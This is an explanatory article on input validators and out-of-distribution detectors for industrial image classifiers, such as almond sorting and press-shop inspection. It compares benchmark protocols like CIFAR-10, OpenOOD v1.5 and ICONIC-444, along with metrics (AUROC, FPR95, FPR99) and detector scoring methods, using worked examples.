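# From small benchmark image datasets to industrial images: how far tests of input validators carry over

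## What an input validator does

An input validator is a program that decides whether an image should reach an image classifier. Image classifiers are neural networks that assign every image to one class from a fixed list. Manufacturers use them to sort food and to check car parts from the press shop. If an image belongs to none of the listed classes, the classifier still assigns it to one of them. The validator is meant to keep such images away from the classifier, or at least to mark the classifier's answer as worthless.

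*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents a large image dataset built with a prototype sorting machine. Items slide down a chute, a camera photographs them in free fall, and a classifier assigns each picture to a class. In one task, it chooses among seven almond classes. If a cigarette butt comes down the chute, the classifier gives it an almond label, because none of its seven outputs means "something else". If that label is for good almonds, the butt can end up in the food. The classifier also gives an almond label to the black frame that the camera delivers when the lamps fail, and to an almond that is badly out of focus.

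Ordinary software often rejects invalid input. A function that computes square roots, for example, raises an error when it receives a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a neural network has no such precondition: it runs on any array of numbers of the right shape, so a classifier of animal pictures returns an animal for a photograph of a car. The classifier's confidence is not a safe substitute for a check. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network for handwritten digits, it assigned a probability of 91% to its chosen digit. According to *Trimming the Risk* (2024), a work on industrial inspection systems, these systems also lose accuracy after installation without raising an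 alarm, as production images drift away from the training images.

### Foreign content and faulty capture

An image is a valid input if it shows the kind of content that engineers built the classifier to handle and was captured as they intended. If either condition fails, the input is invalid, and the classifier should not have to classify it.

Researchers call images in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers, if they come from a different one. Most benchmarks narrow this distinction to class, so that ID images show the classes of the training dataset and outliers show classes the classifier never learned.

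Researchers call foreign content semantic shift, a change in what the image shows. Examples are the cigarette butt among the almonds and a grain of rye on a line whose classifier was trained on twelve varieties of wheat. The rye is the harder case because it looks much like wheat. Outliers that resemble the training images this closely are called near-OOD, and plainly different ones, like the butt, are called far-OOD.

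Faulty capture changes how an object looks in the image. If the object's class can still be recognized, the change is called covariate shift. Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, studied the press shop of a German carmaker, where a failed flash leaves the pressed parts underexposed and the movement of the conveyor belt can blur them. A completely black frame no longer shows any class, so "corruption" is a better term for it. The experts whom Jin and colleagues consulted blamed hardware problems, such as wrong focus or bad lighting, for most misclassifications in daily operation. Although this is testimony rather than a count, it points to faulty capture as the main problem, whereas most detector benchmarks focus on foreign content.

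Riccio and Tonella count an input as valid if a domain expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list. A slightly dark picture of an almond passes this test, even though a lamp has failed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) agree in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a widely used benchmark for detectors. They argue that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake. Jin and colleagues instead want their detector to raise an alarm as soon as the pictures change, so that a worker can fix the flash. The two positions do not really conflict, because one concerns the label and the other the camera, but a plant has to choose between them before it can say what counts as an error. A published benchmark score already depends on the choice made by the people who built the benchmark.

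### Score, threshold and rejection

A detector gives each image $x$ a score $S(x)$ that is meant to rise with how suspicious the image is, and compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with "reject" for their "OOD":

$$
G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject}, & S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{accept}, & S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}
$$

The score may come from the classifier's output probabilities, from values inside the network or from a separate model. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning engineers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

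The threshold has to be set for each application. Riccio and Tonella describe two validators that set it differently. SelfOracle computes scores for the valid training images, fits a statistical distribution to them and lets the user pick a false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, it places the threshold so that 1% of the fitted distribution lies above it. This requires no invalid images, but the rate stays at 1% only while valid images from production score like the training images. DAIV also uses known outliers, trying many thresholds and keeping the one that best separates the outliers from the valid images. Its threshold therefore depends on which outliers the engineers collected, a choice that Riccio and Tonella call critical.

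What happens after a rejection is a separate decision. Krumpl and colleagues mention a failure state, a request for human intervention, or withholding the classification. On the almond line, the machine could stop, an inspector could look at the item, or the item could be discarded. A false rejection wastes one almond if the item is discarded but minutes of production if the machine stops, so a threshold that suits one response can be useless for the other. For inspection systems that regularly retrain themselves on recent production images, *Trimming the Risk* proposes filters that keep low-confidence and strongly shifted images out of the new training set, so that the classifier does not train on its own errors.

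### Run-time checks, batch tests and filters for test images

"Input validation" covers three uses that require different evidence. The almond case is a run-time check, in which the detector gives a result for each image as it arrives.

The press-shop detector of Jin and colleagues instead compares a whole batch of recent images with the training images. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A p-value below 5% counts as drift. Jin and colleagues simulated six camera faults, including noise, blur and wrong exposure, and varied the batch size. The detector caught Gaussian blur and random noise with 50 images. It missed overexposure with 500 images but caught it with 600, so they recommend batches of at least 600. At one part per second, the line would run for ten minutes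 before the alarm.

A batch can also trigger an alarm when every picture in it is valid. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues removed all photographs of normal parts from the batch, leaving only defective ones. The test detected drift, as they wanted, since a sudden run of defects points to a broken press. But a run-time validator should have accepted every picture, because each showed a class that the classifier knew.

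The remaining use comes before deployment, when engineers test classifiers on artificial images and look for wrong labels. They make these images by altering photographs or with generative models. If nobody could recognise what an altered image shows, engineers learn nothing about the classifier when it labels the image wrongly. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that searches photographs of power-grid facilities for anomalies. To prepare for customers in Canada, the company adds snow to pictures from South Korea. Some of the results are usable, but others are so white that even an expert could not find an anomaly, or have snowflakes in places that make no sense.

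The program HiL-TV compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures of similarity, classifies the pair as valid or invalid, and passes doubtful pairs to a person. Its accuracy averaged 97% over the company's images and a public dataset. That figure doesn't apply to a sorting line, because HiL-TV needs an original photograph for comparison and a camera above a chute doesn't provide one. The validators that Riccio and Tonella examined work on single images. They agreed with human assessors in 78% of cases and had trouble with datasets whose images are rich in detail, which suggests they may also struggle with industrial photographs.

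### AUROC and FPR on ten images

Suppose a detector gives the invented scores below to ten test pictures from an almond processing line, five valid and five invalid. A higher score means a more suspicious picture.

| Image | Kind | Score | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond A | valid | 0.05 | accept | accept |
| Almond B | valid | 0.10 | accept | accept |
| Glass shard | outlier | 0.25 | accept | reject |
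| Almond C | valid | 0.30 | accept | reject |
| Almond D | valid | 0.40 | accept | reject |
| Cigarette butt | outlier | 0.50 | accept | reject |
| Almond E | valid | 0.60 | accept | reject |
| Wood pellet | outlier | 0.70 | reject | reject |
| Stone | outlier | 0.80 | reject | reject |
| Black frame | outlier | 0.90 | reject | reject |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random valid image, so guessing gives 50%. Five outliers and five almonds make 25 pairs. The glass shard outscores two almonds, the cigarette butt outscores four, and the other three outliers outscore all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

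*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports on a method for finding defective products. The method's average score on several industrial datasets fell from 90.7% to 48.6% when the test images had artificial noise, blur, and changes of colour and perspective. On another dataset, with real changes of lighting, background and camera angle, its score fell only from 80.7% to 77.0%, so simulated drift may be much harsher than real drift.

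AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a factory has to set one to run a detector. FPR95 (FPR stands for false positive rate) usually means the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of the valid images. FPR99 is the same at 99%. With five almonds, the acceptance rate can only change in steps of 20 points, so both measures require accepting all five. The threshold of 0.65 does so, but it also accepts two of the five outliers, the shard and the butt, so FPR95 and FPR99 are both 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would reject the butt, but also almond E.

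Krumpl and colleagues proposed FPR99, the share of invalid images a validator accepts when it is set to accept 99% of valid ones, because a business can seldom afford to throw away 5% of its good product. Measuring it reliably takes many valid images. With only 100, the validator can reject just one, so a single unusual almond can change the result. Krumpl and colleagues describe ICONIC-444 as the first dataset large enough, which seems too strong, because its almond task has about 2,700 valid test images, while the CIFAR-10 test of Zhang and colleagues has 9,000. Their case for reporting FPR99 is still convincing. ViM, one of the detectors they tested, reached an AUROC of 93.57% against non-food objects, averaged over four sorting tasks, but still accepted 56.64% of those objects at the 99% setting.

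### Two meanings of FPR95

A false positive rate depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers differ on this. Krumpl and colleagues treat valid images as positive, so a true positive is an accepted almond and a false positive is an accepted piece of glass. Their false positive rate is therefore the share of invalid images that the validator accepts, as defined above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of valid images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers.

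On the ten pictures, catching 95% of the outliers means catching all five. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.25, where the detector also flags three of the five almonds. FPR95 is now 60% instead of 40%, for the same detector and the same scores. Both figures are correct, but they should not be compared, and neither should FPR figures from OpenOOD v1.5 and ICONIC-444. The convention can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version, counted valid images as positive, and version 1.5 changed this.

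AUROC doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. FPR does depend on this choice, so the data used for each rate need to be named. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) does this in its supplement, where it specifies the false positive rate on outliers at a true positive rate of 95% on ID data.

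### From CIFAR-10 to the sorting line

CIFAR-10 is a public dataset of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten everyday classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Researchers who test detectors on it treat these photographs as the valid images and take the outliers from elsewhere, mostly other public datasets.

Input validators already scored well on small benchmark datasets in 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10. Their outliers were photographs of scenes, and they based the score only on the classifier's own top probability. An engineer who installs a detector above a conveyor belt based on such a figure assumes that a detector that separates CIFAR-10 images from other photographs will also keep cigarette butts, black frames and unfocused parts away from an industrial classifier, at a threshold that accepts nearly all of the good product.

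## How detectors score an image

A classifier turns a picture into a label in stages, and a detector can take its score from any of them. Each layer of the network passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. The last set before the output is the feature vector $z$, which has 512 entries in ResNet18, one of the networks that Krumpl and colleagues used. The output layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $C$ logits into probabilities:

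$$
p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{f_j(x)}}
$$

Other detectors bypass the classifier and model the images themselves, or compare a whole batch of images with the training set.

### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the class that the classifier chose. The maximum logit score skips the softmax step. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, combines all the logits. With the signs set so that a high score means a suspicious image, the three are:

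$$
S_{\text{MSP}}=-\max_c p_c(x),\qquad S_{\text{logit}}=-\max_c f_c(x),\qquad S_{\text{energy}}=-T\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f_c(x)/T}
$$

$T$ is a temperature. At $T=1$, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out, energy is simply the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. Suppose an invented classifier has the classes whole almond, broken almond and almond shell, and receives three pictures:

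| Image | Logits (whole, broken, shell) | MSP score | Maximum logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole almond | 8, 3, 1 | −0.992 | −8 | −8.01 |
| Chipped almond | 7, 7, 1 | −0.499 | −7 | −7.69 |
| Cigarette butt | 4, −1, −3 | −0.992 | −4 | −4.01 |

The butt's logits are those of the whole almond minus 4. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the two pictures get the same MSP score. The chipped almond gets the most suspicious MSP score, although it is valid and the classifier only splits its probability between two almond classes. The other two scores rank the butt as most suspicious. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave a valid picture a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

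The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. Valid images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel, and MSP loses information that energy keeps. The energy and maximum logit scores are more alike. They differ by at most $\log C$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 5.8 for 324. Krumpl and colleagues found that the average AUROCs of these two scores were 0.3 points apart in their tests.

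Liu and colleagues overstate the case when they also call energy theoretically aligned with the density of the images, meaning how likely the images are under the training distribution. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes its energy but not its class probabilities, and the usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so training doesn't fix the level of the energy. Training does tend to raise the logit of the correct class on training images, which explains why the score often works.

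All three scores assume that foreign images produce weaker or less decisive class outputs than valid ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, where an even spread over ten classes would give 10%. MSP can separate such images from valid ones only because most valid images score even higher. MSP also assumes that the classifier seldom confuses its classes, which is a poor assumption for twelve similar varieties of wheat. With only two classes, such as pass and fail, MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits.

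The score is nevertheless hard to replace as a baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as not easy to beat, and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes it as one of three scores for detecting unknown faults.

### Distances and patterns in the features

Feature-based detectors compare an image's activations with those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis score, the engineer runs the training set through the classifier, computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread within the classes. A new image gets its squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of that spread:

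$$
S_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)
$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that lies 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores $2^2/4=1$. An image that lies 2 units from the mean along the second, where valid images hardly vary, scores $2^2/0.25=16$.

The formula assumes that every class forms one compact cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Almonds might form two clouds, one for those that fall past the camera broad side on and one for those that fall edge on. The class mean would then lie between the two clouds, and a foreign object whose features also fell there would score near zero. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 features, and the almond task of Krumpl and colleagues has about 9,400 training images.

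The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about shape. The detector stores the feature vectors of the training images, scales each to length 1, and measures the distance from the new image to the $k$-th closest of them, $z_{(k)}$:

$$
S_{\text{KNN}}(x)=\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z_{(k)}}{\lVert z_{(k)}\rVert}\right\rVert
$$

An object in the gap between the two almond clouds is now far from every stored image and gets a high score. The difficulty is now choosing $k$. If a rare defect has only 200 training pictures and $k$ is 500, the 500 nearest neighbours of a valid defect must include images from other classes. The 500th may therefore be far away, and the detector may reject defects that the classifier is meant to find.

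ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, and treats the space they span as the normal range of variation. The part of a new feature vector outside this space is the residual $r(x)$. ViM converts the length of the residual into an extra, "virtual" logit and calculates how much softmax probability this logit would take from the real classes:

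$$
S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}+\sum_{c}e^{f_c(x)}}
$$

The factor $\alpha$ is the average highest logit on the training images divided by their average residual length. If these averages are 8 and 2, $\alpha$ is 4. A whole almond with the logits from the table and a residual of 2 then gets a virtual logit of 8 and a score of 0.50. A butt with a residual of 3 gets a virtual logit of 12 and a score above 0.999. ViM assumes that the features of valid images lie along only some directions of the feature space and that those of foreign images also extend in other directions. If the training images are so varied that their features fill most of the space, few directions remain in which an image can have a residual.

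GRAM goes further back, to the intermediate layers. A layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the picture. Let the matrix $F_l$ hold the activations of layer $l$, one row per channel. GRAM computes

$$
G_l^{(p)}=\left(F_l^{\,p}\,(F_l^{\,p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p}
$$

with powers taken entry by entry, for several values of $p$. An entry is large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions, and higher powers give more weight to peaks. For each class, the detector records the lowest and highest value of each entry on the training images. It then compares a new image with the ranges of its predicted class. Values inside the range add nothing to the score, while a value outside adds its relative excess: with a range of 2 to 5, a value of 7 adds $(7-5)/5=0.4$. GRAM adds up the excesses in each layer, divides by the layer's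 average on held-out valid images, and sums over the layers.

These ranges are informative only if valid images of a class resemble one another in texture, lighting and background. Each entry sums over the whole picture, so a cluttered, changing background widens the ranges. A single odd training image also widens them, while too few training images make them too narrow.

Detectors of this kind all benefit from an industrial camera with a fixed background. Krumpl and colleagues measured the ratio of the separation between classes to the spread within them. It was 3.67 on ICONIC-444's task with 324 food classes and 1.31 on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 everyday classes. They attribute the difference to the consistent background and controlled capture, but they also used a larger network for ImageNet, which may account for part of it.

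### Clipping and rescaling activations

ReAct, ASH and SCALE don't produce a score of their own. They change the feature vector, let the output layer compute new logits from it, and then apply an output-based score, usually energy. ReAct cuts every activation down to a limit $c$, which it takes from a percentile of the activations on valid images:

$$
z_i'=\min(z_i,\,c)
$$

The common form of ASH sets the smallest activations of each image to zero and multiplies the rest by $e^{s/s_p}$, where $s$ is the sum of all the activations and $s_p$ is the sum of those it keeps. A variant, ASH-b, sets all the remaining activations to the same value. SCALE multiplies all the activations by the same factor as the common form, without setting any to zero.

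Suppose a classifier's "whole almond" logit is the sum of four activations and the other logits are negligible. A wood pellet sets off one unit very strongly. ReAct has a limit of 3, and the other two methods use the larger half of the activations for $s_p$:

| | Almond | Wood pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3, 2, 2.5, 1 | 1, 2, 0.5, 10 |
| Logit without changes | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Logit after ReAct | 8.5 | 6.5 |
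| Logit after ASH | 25.8 | 37.0 |
| Logit after SCALE | 39.9 | 41.6 |

Before the change, the pellet has a less suspicious energy score than the almond. ReAct reverses this order. ASH and SCALE give the almond a larger scaling factor because its activation is spread more evenly, but the difference is too small to reverse the order. ReAct therefore depends on outliers having isolated peaks, while SCALE depends on valid images having more evenly spread activation.

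The activation pattern that ReAct exploits does not appear equally in all data. Krumpl and colleagues found it on ImageNet, where the average activation of valid images was nearly constant from unit to unit, while that of outliers was lower, more variable and skewed towards high values. On the food images, the two profiles largely overlapped, which left ReAct little to clip. They suggest that shaping methods benefit from many classes, since these methods performed relatively better on the 324-class task. That task also covers far more kinds of food than the almond task, so the number of classes alone may not explain the improvement.

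### Settings that need outliers

Valid images alone can be enough to set a threshold, as with SelfOracle, but hyperparameters, the settings used to compute the score, are harder to choose. ReAct clips activations to change the scores of outliers relative to those of valid images, so valid images alone can't show whether it should clip at the 80th or the 95th percentile.

Krumpl and colleagues tried five values of $k$ for KNN (from 50 to 1,000), six percentiles for ReAct (from 70 to 99), and seven for ASH and SCALE (from 65 to 95). They list no search for MSP, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis, ViM or GRAM. ViM has a setting, the number of directions that count as normal, but a fixed rule can determine it.

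For the search, the researchers used 10,000 images from six non-food classes, which they had removed from the test. They had chosen post-hoc methods because outliers are often unavailable in practice, but this search requires outliers. A food plant that has never collected glass or stones cannot repeat it. If the plant collects only stones, it will get the setting that works best against stones.

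Benchmarks have become stricter about how hyperparameters are chosen. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier works chose them using the test outliers, which makes the results too optimistic. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 1,000 valid images and 1,000 outliers from 20 classes that don't occur among the test outliers, and keep the setting with the best AUROC. This prevents tuning on the test images, but the tuning outliers are still everyday photographs from a public dataset that is also used for part of the test.

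Some methods use outliers to retrain the classifier, so they are no longer post-hoc. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when a valid image has energy above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ or an outlier has energy below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$
L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{valid}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]
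$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy score. Their training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, and they chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on a validation set. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant disease classifiers, derives the margins from the original classifier's energies on valid and outlier validation images. Both procedures need two sets of outliers, one for training and one for setting the margins.

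### Models of the images themselves

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on valid images and use the average squared difference between the $D$ original pixel values $x_i$ and the rebuilt values $\hat{x}_i$ as the score:

$$
S_{\text{AE}}(x)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2
$$

Scoring an image by its autoencoder reconstruction error requires no class labels. The method assumes that valid images vary little enough to fit into the code and that foreign images don't fit. The second assumption can fail for a black frame, which is so simple that an autoencoder trained on almonds may rebuild it almost perfectly. A code that is too long lets the network copy nearly any image, while one that is too short blurs valid detail. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a component that rebuilds the input from a classifier's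 activations. This mixed design beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on some tasks but not all.

Density models estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns the image into a range of plausible codes, described by a mean and a spread. The program draws one code from this range, and the decoder gives a mean and a spread for the pixel values. The probability of the original image under this prediction is the reconstruction probability, and the validator rejects images for which it is low. Dola and colleagues repeated their experiments with PixelCNN++, which predicts the pixels one after another and multiplies the results:

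$$
p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad S(x)=-\log p(x)
$$

To set the thresholds, the researchers used pictures of clothing as outliers for handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 images as outliers for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Tested against these same outlier datasets, the VAE wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and 2.4% of the house numbers, and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothing pictures and 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 images. The researchers avoided using CIFAR-10 as the valid dataset and SVHN as the outliers, because a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The good results therefore come from pairs of datasets on which this known failure doesn't occur.

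The failure follows from what a density measures. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and PixelCNN++ computes the logarithm of the image's density as a sum of one term per value. A term is high when the neighbouring pixels make the value easy to predict. Photographs of house numbers have many smooth, low-contrast surfaces, so almost every term is high. Relatively few terms depend on whether those surfaces form a digit or an airplane. On a sorting line with a plain backdrop, much of the sum would come from the backdrop rather than the object.

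A high density also does not make an image typical. Suppose a model treats an image's 3,072 values as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. This sum is about 3,072 for a typical draw and 0 for a uniform image of zeros, so the uniform image's log density is about 1,536 higher, although the model would practically never generate it. Similarly, a frame that shows only the empty backdrop could get a higher density than any image of an almond. An engineer can reject unusually high densities as well as low ones, but foreign images whose density falls within the valid range will still pass.

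### Tests on batches of images

Batch tests, like the one in the press shop, compare feature vectors rather than images, because statistical tests work poorly on thousands of pixel values. The vectors can come from a classifier or an autoencoder. The p-value estimates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test handles one feature at a time. For every value $t$, it takes the share of training images and the share of batch images whose feature is at most $t$, and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

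$$
D=\max_t\left|F_{\text{train}}(t)-F_{\text{batch}}(t)\right|
$$

Larger batches make smaller shifts detectable. With 5,000 training images, the gap must exceed a threshold of about 0.19 to raise an alarm at the 5% level for a batch of 50, and 0.06 for a batch of 600. Testing many features increases the chance of a false alarm, so a common correction divides the 5% by the number of features. For 32 features, the thresholds rise to about 0.27 and 0.08.

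Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a similarity function $k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical feature vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. If $a$ and $a'$ are two different training images and $b$ and $b'$ two different batch images, then

$$
\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}
$$

where the bars stand for averages over all pairs. The result is close to zero if images are as similar across the two samples as within them. To get a p-value, the program shuffles the images between the samples many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the real one. MMD can detect a change in how two features vary together even when each feature alone looks the same as before, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses.

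Neither test needs outliers to set its alarm limit. The width $\sigma$ can be set from the typical distance between images, but examples or simulations of a particular camera fault are needed to choose features and a batch size that catch it. Both tests assume that the images are independent draws and that the mix of classes stays the same. Images of consecutive parts from one press run resemble each other more than random training images do, so the real false-alarm rate can be well above 5%.

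## How a CIFAR-10 detection test is built

Alex Krizhevsky assembled CIFAR-10 at the University of Toronto in 2009. According to the dataset's entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *CIFAR-10* (2021), its original purpose was to evaluate generative models, which produce new images. Researchers only later made it a standard test for classifiers, and then for detectors.

CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, the web collection from which Liu and colleagues took their training outliers, but has more reliable labels. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the creators of Tiny Images have since retracted it because pictures from the web can contain sensitive information. CIFAR-10 is still in use.

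CIFAR-10's ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 6,000 images each. The documentation of OpenIMAJ, a software library for image analysis, lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 randomly selected test images per class. The valid images in a detection test are therefore evenly divided among the classes, whereas an almond line may have hundreds of whole almonds for every broken one.

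In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) counted the datasets used in 63 papers on detectors from 2015 to 2021. CIFAR-10 appeared in 55 of them (87%), always as a source of valid images. In 39 papers it also supplied outliers for some other dataset. Recalcati and colleagues say it is popular because its small images allow quick experiments and because a new method is easier to compare with older ones on the same data.

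Training on CIFAR-10 takes much less computing time than training on ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, 24 times as many as CIFAR-10, and at the usual size of 224 by 224, each image has 49 times as many pixels. One pass through the ImageNet training set therefore processes nearly 1,200 times as many pixels. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers on a single graphics card, but on ImageNet they had to leave out three training methods because they lacked the computing power.

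The usual starting point is the test that Hendrycks and Gimpel presented at a conference in 2017. Later researchers kept its design, with valid images from one dataset and outliers from others, but chose their own outliers. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of outliers. Yang and colleagues had already complained that results for some methods were reported only on datasets where those methods did well. Scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, and Yang and colleagues considered a further improvement from 99.2% to 99.4% worthless.

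### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

OpenOOD fixes the data, the training and the measures, so that detectors differ only in how they work. Zhang and colleagues run the CIFAR-10 test of version 1.5 in these steps:

1. They train a ResNet18 classifier on the 50,000 training images for 100 passes. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images is 95.06%.
2. They reserve 1,000 test images and some separate outliers for choosing the detector's settings, which leaves 9,000 valid test images.
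3. The detector scores the valid images and six datasets of outliers, which gives one AUROC per outlier dataset.
4. They average the AUROCs of the two near-OOD datasets, and separately those of the four far-OOD datasets.
5. They repeat the test with two more classifiers, trained from scratch in the same way, and report the mean and standard deviation of the three runs.

| Outlier dataset | Group | Content | Overlapping images removed |
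|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | objects from 100 other classes | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | near | objects from 200 ImageNet classes | 1,203 |
| MNIST | far | handwritten digits | none |
| SVHN | far | house numbers | none |
| Textures | far | surfaces such as brick or grass | none |
| Places365 | far | indoor and outdoor scenes | 1,305 |

Zhang and colleagues assigned the groups by content. Like CIFAR-10 images, near-OOD images show a specific object, such as a bottle or an apple. Digits, textures and scenes differ from CIFAR-10 in meaning and in simple pixel properties, so they should be easier to detect.

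CIFAR-100 is the cleanest comparison of the six. Like CIFAR-10, it is a subset of Tiny Images, and a file on Krizhevsky's dataset page maps its images to their entries in that collection. Because both datasets come from the same collection, a detector can rely little on differences in how the images were made and has to respond to what they show.

Each dataset in a group counts equally towards the group's average score, whatever its size. Suppose a detector reaches 99% on MNIST, 98% on SVHN, 97% on Textures and 78% on Places365. Its far-OOD score is 93%, which looks good even though the detector is weak on scenes. An engineer whose camera might photograph an empty conveyor belt would want the four scores separately. Zhang and colleagues publish the scores for each dataset online.

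Results from the two versions of OpenOOD are not interchangeable. In the first version, Yang and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where version 1.5 has SVHN. They also removed 1,207 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet instead of 1,203, and trained each classifier only once. The first version allowed the same classes to appear in both the training outliers and the test outliers, so a detector could learn to recognise the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a separate set of training outliers for version 1.5. They took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and dropped 203 that were related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597.

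The CIFAR-10 test covers only foreign content. Version 1.5 also has tests that count blurred or restyled pictures as valid, but only for ImageNet.

### CIFAR-10 results from 2023

The table lists some of the AUROCs, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023. Other researchers can add newer methods to the project's public leaderboard, so the table is not a current ranking.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
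|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 |
| ViM | 88.68 ± 0.28 | 93.48 ± 0.24 |
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 ± 0.47 | 91.10 ± 0.89 |
| ReAct | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 90.42 ± 1.41 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 |
| ASH | 75.27 ± 1.04 | 78.49 ± 2.58 |
| GRAM | 58.66 ± 4.83 | 71.73 ± 3.20 |
| LogitNorm (changes the training) | 92.33 ± 0.08 | 96.74 ± 0.06 |
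| Outlier exposure (trains with outliers) | 94.82 ± 0.21 | 96.00 ± 0.13 |

The best post-hoc detectors are only slightly ahead of MSP. KNN leads it by 2.6 points on near-OOD images, and ViM leads it by 2.8 points on far-OOD images. Energy is slightly below MSP on near-OOD images and slightly above it on far-OOD images, but both differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so a test of a single trained classifier could easily have found the opposite order. GRAM is the weakest detector in the table and is not far above chance on near-OOD images.

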